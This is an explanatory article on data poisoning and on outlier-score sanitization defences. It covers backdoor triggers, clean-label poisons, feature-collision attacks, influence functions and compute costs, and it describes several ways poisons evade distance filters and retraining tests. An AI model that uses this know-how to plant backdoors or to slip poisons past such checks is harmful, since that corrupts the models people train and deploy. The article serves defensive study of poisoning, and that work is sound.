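# Why outlier scores in feature space are used to detect data poisoning, and where they fail

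## What data poisoning is and what an outlier score measures

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers gather much of their data from the web and from users, so an attacker may need only a user account or a web page that a crawler will visit. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists cases outside the laboratory, including an attempt to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. A common defence is to give every training example an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is among the others, and to delete the highest-scoring examples before training. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes removing outliers as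 a first line of defence.

Attackers have three aims, one of which is to lower a model's overall accuracy. For example, a spammer can fill messages with words from ordinary mail, so that a spam filter trained on them as spam starts to block legitimate messages. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes an attack that raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though a filter removed outliers first. According to NIST, a model's owner usually notices this kind of damage because the standard performance figures drop.

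Other attackers want the model to misclassify one chosen input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, using a network that distinguished photographs of dogs from those of fish. They picked a fish photograph as the target, added one doctored dog photograph to 1,800 training images and retrained the network's last layer. The model then classified the fish as a dog. They repeated the attack on 1,099 different targets, both dogs and fish, and it worked every time, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%.

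The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) points out that a backdoor attack also requires someone to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use, whereas the other attacks only require changing the training data.

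### Wrong labels and clean labels

A poisoned training example for a classifier consists of an input and a label, which may be true or false. In the usual backdoor attack, the label is false. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) shows typical examples, which are photographs of things other than birds, each with a small black-and-white pattern in one corner and the label "bird". The model learns to associate the pattern with that label. Anyone who looks at the pictures can see that the labels are wrong.

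A clean-label poison is a training example whose label is correct for its visible content. Turner and colleagues first tried adding the pattern to images that really belonged to the target class. Even at a poison rate of 25%, this attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class, because the model could recognise a bird, for example, without relying much on the pattern. They then altered each image slightly to raise the error of a separately trained model, while keeping the bird recognisable to a person. This made the bird harder for the model to recognise, so the model relied more on the pattern and the backdoor worked.

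The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that the choice of label strongly influences which countermeasures work. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) notes that clean-label points can fool human experts and still be statistical outliers. Whether a statistical test detects such points depends largely on what it measures.

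### From a photograph to a score

Defenders compare examples by their feature vectors rather than their pixels, because two pictures of the same dog from slightly different angles differ at almost every pixel. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network called an encoder produces from an input, and feature space is the space of all such vectors. Shafahi and colleagues take the vector from the penultimate layer of an image classifier, just before the layer that outputs a class. In their dog-and-fish network, it has 2,048 entries. Few of these entries would match a concept that has an English name, but inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar vectors.

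Distance in feature space is usually ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one list from the other entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A short distance stands for likeness as the encoder measures it, which can differ a good deal from likeness to the eye. The doctored dog photograph shows how far the two can drift apart. Shafahi and colleagues searched for an image x that made this sum as small as possible:

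‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the encoder, t the target fish, b an ordinary dog photograph and β a weight. The term with b kept the picture looking like the dog to a person, and the term with t moved its feature vector close to the fish's.

An outlier score reduces such distances to one number per example. The simplest score that Koh and colleagues consider is an example's distance from the centre of its class, ‖f(x) − c‖, where c is the average of the feature vectors of all examples with the same label. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per photograph and the dogs' centre lay at (2, 1). A dog photograph at (5, 5) would score √(3² + 4²) = 5, and it would stand out if nearly every other dog scored below 2. The defender then removes either the examples that score above a chosen value or a chosen share of the data with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues delete the highest-scoring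 5% of each class and train on what remains. Other scores, such as the distance to near neighbours or a model's error on the example, can be used in the same procedure.

The procedure comes from network security. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues wanted to repair intrusion detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns the attack as normal and misses it from then on. They cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector on each. These hundred detectors voted on every packet in another 100 hours of traffic, and a packet's score was the weighted share of votes that called it abnormal. They removed packets that scored above a cut-off and trained a final detector on the rest. With good settings, a detector named Anagram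 went from catching none of the attacks on three hosts to catching all of them, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of normal packets. The method followed the same steps of scoring examples, removing the suspicious ones and training on the rest, although it used no feature space or distances. Koh and colleagues credit the group with bringing the term "data sanitization" into machine learning, where it now covers any defence that deletes suspicious examples before training.

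### Why an odd position should mean a harmful example

An outlier score measures where an example lies relative to the others. An example is poisonous if training on it makes the model do something the attacker wants that it otherwise would not do. A defender could test for this effect directly by retraining without the suspect examples, but that usually takes too much computation, so the outlier score serves as a proxy. It can flag useful examples and miss poisoned ones. A clear photograph of a rare dog breed may help the model yet lie far from all the other dog photographs, while a poisoned photograph may lie close to the others in its class.

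Koh and colleagues give the reasoning meant to close this gap, although the attacks in their paper defeat five filters based on it. If the poisoned examples resemble the clean ones, training on them is like training on slightly more clean data, and the model should change little. An attacker who wants a different model must therefore supply examples that differ from the clean data. By this reasoning, a defender can prevent the attack by deleting examples that differ too much.

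The failed recipe of Turner and colleagues offers some evidence for the starting point. Its poison resembled clean data, apart from the pattern in the corner, and had little effect. They explain that gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model most on the examples the model gets wrong, so an example it already handles well barely changes the model.

The argument is most convincing for attacks on overall accuracy, the setting Koh and colleagues study. In such an attack, a few per cent of the data has to change the model's answers on a good fraction of all inputs, and inconspicuous examples seem unlikely to do that. An attack on one input, or on inputs with a trigger, requires a much smaller change. The single dog photograph succeeded while leaving overall accuracy almost untouched. So even if poison that resembles clean data changes the model little, that change may be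 the one the attacker wanted. For these attacks, the defender has to hope that the poison differs from clean data in some way that the score measures.

As a rule for deleting data, then, the argument needs three premises.

Poisons must be a minority because the defender works out what is normal from the same data that the attacker has tampered with, and enough poison changes what counts as normal. Cretu and colleagues assume that attacks are a minority in any long stretch of traffic. When they put one attack into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Filters that rely on class centres have the same weakness. For a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a filter built on centres computed from the poisoned data when poison made up 5% or less of the data. At 30%, their attack raised the test error to 40%.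 If the defender had known the true centres, no attack could have raised the error above roughly 7%.

Poisons must also differ from clean examples in the features measured. NIST bases data sanitization on this premise, writing that poisoned samples "are typically different than regular training samples". The difference has to show up as distance in the feature space that the defender uses, which depends on the encoder. In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog to target a photograph of an airplane. Under the original network, the frog's feature vector lay on top of the airplane's, which made it an outlier among examples labeled "frog". They then retrained every layer of the network with the altered frog in the training set. The early layers adjusted until the picture lay among the other frogs again, so it was no longer an outlier.

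Outlier detection also requires that few clean examples look as odd as the poisons. A cut-off removes the highest-ranked examples, so it also removes unusual clean ones. *Data Sanitization* (2007), an earlier paper by Cretu's group, warned that "rare but legitimate events will be removed". Steinhardt and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that clean outliers may exist but don't strongly affect the model. That seems reasonable for an occasional blurred snapshot, but less so for the only six pictures of a rare breed, since the model has nothing else to learn that breed from.

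### Counting hits and misses

We can define the usual measures using counts from a small experiment by Turner and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used its error on each of 50,000 training images as the outlier score. The scores above use distance instead of error, but the measures are calculated the same way. Of the 50,000 images, 100 were poisons with false labels, and about 20 of these were among the 300 highest scorers. The table shows the measures for a hypothetical defender who deletes those 300 images. Attack success rate requires a separate test on the finished model, and the counts for it are invented.

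| Measure | What it divides | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | poisons removed, by all poisons | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False positive rate | clean examples removed, by all clean examples | 280 / 49,900 | 0.56% |
| Precision | poisons removed, by all examples removed | 20 / 300 | 6.7% |
| Attack success rate | test images of other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger, by all such images tested | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |

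Deleting 300 images at random would catch fewer than one poison on average, so the score does help find poisons. But four in five poisons stay in the training set, and fourteen of every fifteen deleted images are clean. The false positive rate is still tiny because it is a fraction of all the clean images, which outnumber the poisons by about 500 to one. With that ratio, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the clean images means deleting far more clean images than poisons.

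Recall, precision and the false positive rate are calculated by counting training examples, while attack success rate measures the model's behavior. For an attack on a single chosen input, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model misclassifies that input. High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the poisons the filter misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. The attack with the doctored dog photograph used only one poison, so a filter would have needed 100% recall to stop it.

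## What retraining and model inspection cost, and what a score saves

The most direct way to test a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and checking whether the bad behavior remains.

Let S be the training set, z one example in it, and q an input paired with the answer that worries the defender, such as the photograph of a fish with the label "dog". Let L(q; S) be the loss on q of a model trained on S, a number that falls as the model becomes more confident of that answer. The leave-one-out effect of z is

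Δ(z) = L(q; S without z) − L(q; S)

A large positive value means the model gives the worrying answer largely because of z. The attack with the doctored dog photograph would be an easy case because only one of the 1,801 images is poisoned and only the network's last layer has to be retrained, but the defender would still have to know which fish image to check.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. If one training run takes half an hour on one GPU (the type of processor that most neural networks run on), leaving out each image in turn and retraining takes 50,000 × 0.5 = 25,000 GPU-hours, or almost three years on a single GPU.

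The half hour is an assumption, and actual training times vary widely. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues trained small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 in about 40 seconds each, running three at a time on every GPU. At that pace, 16 GPUs could complete 50,000 runs on the full dataset in about a day. Language models take much longer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, reports a median of 23 hours per training run on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so 50,000 such runs would take more than a million GPU-hours. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limits its main retraining checks to models with up to 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), mostly because of the compute required.

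Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of removing one example. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, retrained each of three language models 50 times, leaving out a different text sequence each time. To detect the tiny differences, they started every run from the same parameters, used high-precision arithmetic and turned off randomness in training. A defender who trains without these controls would probably need several runs per example.

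A defender can reduce the computation by testing only the most suspicious examples. Testing 1,000 takes 500 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on one GPU. The defender needs some way to choose these examples, and an outlier score is the obvious candidate. Retraining can then identify clean images on the shortlist, but it can't catch poisons that the score ranked too low to be included. In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, even flawless retests of the 300 highest-scoring images would have left four in five poisons in the training set.

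### When removing one poison changes nothing

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisons when 150 would have been enough. If the defender removes any one of them and retrains, the attack still works with the other 249, so Δ(z) is close to zero for every poison. After 25,000 GPU-hours, the defender wrongly concludes that all 250 are clean.

Attackers may well plant more poisons than they need. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, planted 250 poisons in Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, and their attack worked in 30% of trials. After they removed an average of 126 poisons, it still worked in 10%. In those cases, probably no single poison was essential. Testing pairs of images instead would not help much, because there are about 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 images, and removing two poisons may change as little as removing one.

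Groups of examples are easier to test when the defender knows each example's source. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a defence, in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, that compares a model's performance with and without the data from one source. The number of training runs then depends on the number of sources. This should work well against an attacker with one account, but poorly against one who spreads poisoned examples over hundreds.

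Random-subset retraining removes many examples at once without any such information. For each of their experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. In one demonstration they had put a small red square on 1% of the images and given them all the same label. They measured each model's margin on such an image, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other. Let g(k) be the average margin over models that had not seen the image and whose training data contained exactly k poisons. The strength of the trigger is

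s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more poison helps the attack. In this demonstration it was consistently positive.

A defender can't count the poisons in a subset without knowing which images they are. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore fitted a formula for each image that predicts its margin by adding up one weight for every training image in the subset. This gives a table of 50,000 by 50,000 weights, each estimating how much training on one image raises the model's margin on another. Training on one poison raises the margin on other poisons, so the poisons should form a group with large weights among themselves. An exact search for this group would take too long, so the researchers ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. They gave high scores to images that appeared often in the results.

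Removing the top 10% of images, or 20% in one case, brought attack success below 4% in all eight settings, from between 16% and 99% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In these tests, the extra computing gave better protection than Spectral Signatures, an outlier score that needs only one trained model to compute its feature vectors. Spectral Signatures did about as well on two of the four clean-label attacks, but three of the four attacks with false labels still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

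But the method assumes that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other pattern found in equally many images. Khaddaj and colleagues saw this assumption fail when they poisoned 5% of the images with false labels. A random half of the data then contained about 1,250 poisons, and one more made essentially no difference. They ranked images by the trigger's estimated effect on each and checked the ranking against the true list of poisons. A random poison outranked a random clean image only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, each subset contained fewer poisons and the figure rose to 99%. Without the list, a real defender would find it much harder to notice that the subsets were too large.

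An outlier score can still detect surplus poisons, because a poison can be far from the clean examples whether or not the attack needs it. But large numbers of poisons shift the class centres. Tiny ImageNet has 500 photographs per class, so 250 poisons with the same label would make up half the class.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Leave-one-out retraining requires a worrying answer from the model to check, and a defender often has none. Reject on Negative Impact, a defence developed for email spam filters, instead uses accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The defender trains one model with the suspect example and one without it, then compares their accuracy. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version first measures how much other examples shift the accuracy, then rejects a suspect whose effect is unusually bad by comparison.

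This method again needs about one training run per example, so full-size runs for 50,000 images would take 25,000 GPU-hours. It is far more practical for spam filters that count words, because they train almost instantly. A defender can also keep the runs short by adding each suspect example to a small base set.

A suspect example that does no harm when tested with a small base set may still do harm in the full training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on small sets of poisons, and sometimes the model failed to learn the backdoor. When they mixed the same poisons with clean examples of the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. Their explanation is that poisons alone leave it ambiguous which feature should set off the behaviour, and the clean examples single out the trigger.

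Reject on Negative Impact makes most sense for attacks on overall accuracy. The street-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues barely lowered accuracy on clean images even with all its poisons in place, so the effect of any one poison would be far too small to detect. Clean-label poisons can even raise that accuracy, because a correctly labeled picture of a bird with a small pattern in the corner is still a useful training example.

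Testing groups of examples for their effect on accuracy can work much better. Khaddaj and colleagues also tried Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence based on the assumption that poisons do not improve accuracy on clean examples. It kept attack success below 1% in six of the eight settings. The exceptions, at 10% and 26%, were the two settings in which the attacker changed correctly labelled images only by adding the trigger. One would expect this if those images were still useful for training.

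### Estimating the effect with influence functions

An influence function estimates Δ(z) without retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes it as the effect of an infinitesimal change in one example's weight during training. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples. If z gets a little extra weight ε in that average, the best parameters move by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast the loss would change with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on q gives the change in that loss. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so

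Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Ignoring H, the result is high when the two gradients point in the same direction, which means a training step that helps the model with z also helps it give the answer in q. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, where a single example can move the parameters further.

The defender needs one trained model, a gradient for q and a gradient for every training example. H is the hard part because of its size. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed influence only for 130 million parameters that they had added to a language model of four billion. Even for these, H would have about 17 quadrillion entries. They and many others therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from much smaller tables.

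The formula estimates the effect of removing one example while all the others stay, so it should also have trouble when there are more poisons than the attack needs. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence, although they traced invented facts rather than poisons. They taught models each fact through 1 to 50 documents, then tried to find the documents behind a given answer. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right one first 70% of the time. With 50 per fact, only 45% of the right documents were in its top 50. Ranking documents by shared keywords found them all in about six seconds without a GPU, partly because the invented names appeared nowhere else.

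Two changes repaired much of this. One used a different loss to compute the gradients, and the other counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, or pieces of words, in each document. With both changes, EK-FAC reached 100% on the invented names, but only 55% on a second task, in which the documents taught rules for sorting objects.

A defender also has to choose q. With no known target or trigger, the loss on validation data is a natural substitute. With that choice, the influence function becomes a version of Reject on Negative Impact that needs less compute, and it will tend to miss the same attacks.

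### What influence costs on language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) describes accurate influence functions as computationally demanding for large language models because they require calculations with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives figures for the computation required, some of them surprisingly low.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, training 275 models, nearly all of them to check the influence results, took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on L40S GPUs. Training took about 30 times as many GPU hours, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the chips differ.

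Yu and colleagues needed more computing time for fewer documents. Scoring 5,000 documents against 200 questions took 39 hours on an A100 GPU, although that run covered three methods and two versions of the loss, with separate scores for every token. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so 50,000 would take close to 400 hours.

With Liu and colleagues' software, four H200 GPUs processed 83.9 sequences per second for a model with 7 billion parameters and 5.6 per second for one with 110 billion. At those rates, 50,000 sequences would take about ten minutes for the smaller model and two and a half hours for the larger. Liu and colleagues saved time by compressing the gradients and scoring against one to four queries instead of 200. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes another faster method, which avoids fitting H. This method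 was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models in the paper's comparison.

Compute alone no longer rules out influence functions for a language model, but accuracy may be the bigger worry. Liu and colleagues compared influence estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The ranking from compressed EK-FAC had a correlation of only 0.30 with the ranking from retraining, where 1 is perfect agreement. The uncompressed version reached 0.40 but took 57 minutes instead of two. A different method, which follows the updates made during training, reached 0.63 in under three minutes, but it requires a record of the training run.

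Comparing feature vectors is even faster, but it can be less accurate. Yu and colleagues also ranked documents by how closely their feature vectors matched the question's. This took seven minutes for 5,000 documents instead of 39 hours, but it found practically none of the right ones. Half of those documents were decoys worded like the questions, but even on smaller sets without decoys, the method found only about a tenth of the right ones. Their test measured similarity to a question, not an outlier score, but it suggests that a fast comparison in feature space may miss what the model learned from a document.

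### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Trigger reconstruction instead examines the finished model. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. In a clean model, this change should be fairly large for every class. If a small patch is enough for one class, the patch is probably a trigger or something that works like one. The search uses gradients to adjust the patch while the model stays fixed, so a classifier with ten classes needs ten searches and no retraining.

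The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the attacker's class beforehand, but the method needs clean images, 1,000 verified ones according to Han and colleagues. Checking that many is difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators looked for poisons from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered features and correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another type of detector perform worse than chance.

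Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger being small. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a larger trigger that is still hard to notice, such as a hat pasted onto the photographs. Neural Cleanse also can't detect an attack on a single chosen input, like the fish, because that kind of attack doesn't use a trigger.

Even a successful search shows only that the model has a backdoor, not which training examples caused it. The defender could look for the recovered patch in the training images, but that patch may only roughly resemble the original.

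Inspection may be the only option for someone who downloads a finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from language models, gives the defender the model's parameters but neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Outlier scores can't help in this situation because the defender has no training examples to score.

### The bill for 50,000 images

Han and colleagues timed their defence on CIFAR-10. Training the encoder took about 30 minutes on an RTX A5000, a workstation GPU, and scoring all 50,000 images took four minutes. They trained the encoder on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and reused it for every attack and dataset they tested.

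Their score compares each image with 22 that someone has already checked, two of them known poisons, so it is not a pure outlier score. With this help, it caught nearly all the poisons in their single-target attacks on CIFAR-10. The time is still a fair guide to how long an outlier score would take with a similar encoder, because both need one feature vector per image. A score based on class centres then needs only one distance per image, instead of 22 comparisons.

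The table is still based on the assumption that a full training run takes half an hour and a run on half the data takes 15 minutes.

| Test | Work | GPU-hours | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 50,000 full runs | 25,000 | a worrying answer to check |
| Reject on Negative Impact, with full-size runs | 50,000 full runs | 25,000 | validation data with correct labels |
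| Random subsets, as Khaddaj and colleagues used them | 100,000 runs on half the data | 25,000 | a trigger that is the strongest pattern in the data |
| Leave-one-out retraining on a shortlist | 1,000 full runs | 500 | a worrying answer and a good shortlist |
| Scoring, with encoder training | one encoder training and one pass over the images | about 0.6 | poisons that stand out in feature space |
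| Scoring with an existing encoder | one pass over the images | about 0.07 | the same |

Retraining for every image would take about 44,000 times as much compute as training an encoder and scoring once. Retraining only for the shortlisted images would still take almost 900 times as much. The gap shrinks when training is fast. Khaddaj and colleagues spent just under 400 GPU-hours on each set of 100,000 small models, which a well-funded team could afford for an important dataset. The gap grows with model size, because every retraining test requires a longer training run, while scoring with an existing encoder takes the same compute whatever model is trained afterwards.

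For text, the defence in *SCOUT* (2025) adds a comparable 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run. It trains a temporary model and looks for words that consistently push that model's predictions towards one class. *SCOUT* shows that screening examples without measuring distances in feature space can also take less time than one extra training run.

### Reasons to use scores when compute is no obstacle

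Even with unlimited computing power, a defender could run every retraining in the table and still not know what to look for. Leave-one-out retraining starts from a suspicious prediction, and before release only the attacker knows which fish image is the target. A defender can compute an outlier score from just the training data and an encoder, without knowing the target or trigger and without validation labels. Some methods also require a guess at how much of the data is poisoned. The Spectral Signatures implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets this guess to 33% by default, far above the poison rates in most of the attacks described so far.

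An encoder from elsewhere also lets the defender score and delete examples before training the model. Leave-one-out retraining, influence functions and scores based on the model's own activations usually start from a model that has already learned from the poisons, so the defender must train again after deleting the suspect examples.

Scoring also gives each example its own number, so a defender can delete the highest-scoring examples, have a person check them, or change the cut-off later without recomputing the scores. Trigger reconstruction might show that a model is unsafe without showing which of 50,000 training images to remove.

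The software is also easy to get. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, which groups the examples in each class by their feature vectors and looks for a suspicious group. Both return a list marking each training example as clean or poisoned. Reject on Negative Impact is in the same module and returns the same kind of list, but the user has to supply validation data and wait for retraining.

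## Scoring examples by distance to class centres and neighbours

Once a defender has a feature vector for every training example, the simplest outlier scores need only the distances between those vectors. The scores depend heavily on what the distance is measured to. For example, suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each of eight photographs labelled "dog". Dogs A to D are standing, and their vectors are close together. Dogs E to G are lying down, and their vectors form a looser group further to the right. The eighth photograph, P, is a poison that the attacker altered to move its feature vector up towards the fish, whose class centre is at (5, 9).

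| Photograph | Position | Centre score | Slab score | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 4.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (2, 0) | 3.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E | (9, 1) | 4.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| F | (10, 0) | 5.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
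| G | (10, 2) | 5.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| P (poison) | (5, 3) | 2.0 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

### Scores based on class centres

The centre score, ‖f(x) − c‖, is the distance from an example's features f(x) to its class average c. The coordinates of the eight photographs average to (5, 1). The poison scores √(0² + 2²) = 2, and F scores √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1. The poison has the lowest score, and a defender who deletes the highest scorers would first remove F and G, two ordinary photographs of dogs lying down. The score works best when a class forms one round cloud. Here the class has two groups, and its centre falls in the empty space between them, close to the poison.

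The slab score counts only distance along the line between two class centres. With c′ as the centre of the other class, it is

|(c − c′)ᵀ(f(x) − c)|

Koh and colleagues explain that the centre score treats every direction in feature space equally, while the slab score uses only the direction from one class centre to the other. The values in the table are divided by the distance between the two centres, which doesn't change the ranking. The fish centre is straight above the dog centre, so the slab score depends only on height, and the poison has the highest score, 2. But a photograph at (30, 1), far from every dog, would score zero. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore used both scores and kept only examples that passed both.

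Mahalanobis distance takes account of how far the class normally spreads in each direction:

√((f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c))

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies within the class and how much each pair of features varies together. The dogs have a variance of 14.5 horizontally and 1 vertically, so two units upwards add more to the score than five units sideways. The poison again scores highest, with 2.1 against 1.9 for F. The gap is small partly because the poison itself supplies half of the vertical variance. If the defender could compute the centre and Σ from the seven clean dogs alone, the poison would score 3.5 and F 2.0.

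Mahalanobis distance also needs plenty of data. With 2,048 features, Σ has about 4.2 million entries. The dog-and-fish dataset has only 1,800 training images, and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than features. The defender then has to reduce the number of features or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

### Scores based on neighbours

A neighbour score is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. Koh and colleagues set k to 5, but 2 is enough for eight photographs. The poison's nearest neighbour is D, at √(3² + 2²) = 3.6, and its second nearest is C, at √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, so its score is 4.2. No other photograph scores above 2. The poison ranks last by the centre score but first by the neighbour score, because the neighbour score doesn't depend on the overall shape of the class. A dog in a small group far from the centre can still have close neighbours,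 and so a low neighbour score.

The defender also has to decide which examples count as neighbours. Koh and colleagues' definition includes the whole training set, regardless of label. Suppose three fish photographs lie at (4, 4), (6, 4) and (5, 5). The poison's second-nearest neighbour is then a fish 1.4 away, so the poison scores lower than F and G. If the defender searches only among examples labelled "dog", the poison's score stays at 4.2. Searching within the class therefore works better against poisons that lie near another class, including ordinary images with false labels.

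Groups of different density cause another problem. A cut-off low enough to catch a stray example beside a tight group may delete an entire loose one. The local outlier factor deals with this by comparing an example's density with that of its neighbours:

LOF(x) = (average of ρ over the k nearest neighbours of x) / ρ(x)

The density ρ(x) is 1 divided by the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. If a neighbour is closer to x than to its own k-th neighbour, the calculation uses the distance to that k-th neighbour instead, which evens out small random differences. The poison has a density of 1/3.9 and its neighbours C and D each have a density of 1, so its factor is 3.9. F has the same density as G and a slightly higher one than E, so its factor is 0.9, although its neighbours are up to twice as far away as A's. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced the score and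 argued that giving each object a degree of being an outlier is often more meaningful than a yes or no.

### Computing the scores

Computing the class centres takes one pass over the feature vectors, and scoring each example by its distance to a centre takes another. For 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, the second pass needs about 100 million subtractions. An exact neighbour search compares 1.25 billion pairs of images, which takes about 2.6 trillion subtractions, or 25,000 times as many. If the images are split equally among ten classes, searching only within each class reduces this to a tenth. A modern GPU can do that much arithmetic in seconds, so for a dataset of this size, computing either score takes much less time than computing the feature vectors.

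The difference matters for larger datasets, because ten times as many examples means a hundred times as many pairs. A billion examples would give about 500 quadrillion pairs. Defenders can instead use approximate search, which sorts the vectors into regions and compares each one only with vectors in nearby regions. The search sometimes misses a true neighbour and overestimates the distance, which makes some clean examples look more unusual than they are.

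An even simpler score measures an example's distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen examples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested this score in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. The work per example does not grow with the dataset. The local outlier factor needs a full neighbour search, but adds little work if the program stores each example's neighbours.

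### Scoring before training

All these scores take the encoder as given. If the defender trained it earlier on data that the attacker could not reach, the poisons have not affected the feature space, which can determine whether they stand out. A defender who scored the altered frog of Shafahi and colleagues with the original network would have had a chance to delete it before retraining moved it among the other frogs.

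The scores depend on what the encoder represents. Suppose an attacker adds a small pattern to the corner of a bird photograph and the encoder ignores the corner. The altered photograph then has the same feature vector as the original, so if it is still labelled "bird", no score computed from the vectors can reveal the change. A dog photograph with the same pattern and the label "bird" may still stand out, because its vector lies among those of other dogs. An encoder could plausibly ignore such a pattern, since developers often train encoders to give similar vectors to cropped or recoloured versions of the same image.

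The blind spot does little harm if the defender keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a last layer on top of it, because the pattern can't influence that layer either. It matters when the defender uses the encoder only to filter the data and then trains a different network from scratch, because that network may learn the pattern easily.

### What a distance filter can guarantee

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore asked what the most damage any attack could do would be if all its poisons had to pass the filter. They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and filters that combine the centre and slab scores.

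Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker can add εn poisons. For any fixed model θ, the most harmful choice is to put every poison at the permitted point where the model's loss is highest. The average loss is then

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ at any permitted point)

Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned data. Whatever the attacker does, that minimum can't exceed the smallest value of U(θ) over all models. The loss on the clean data alone can't exceed it either, because the loss on the poisoned points is never negative. To find this bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly found the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusted the model to it. Together, these points form a working attack, which can be used to test whether a real attacker could come close to the bound.

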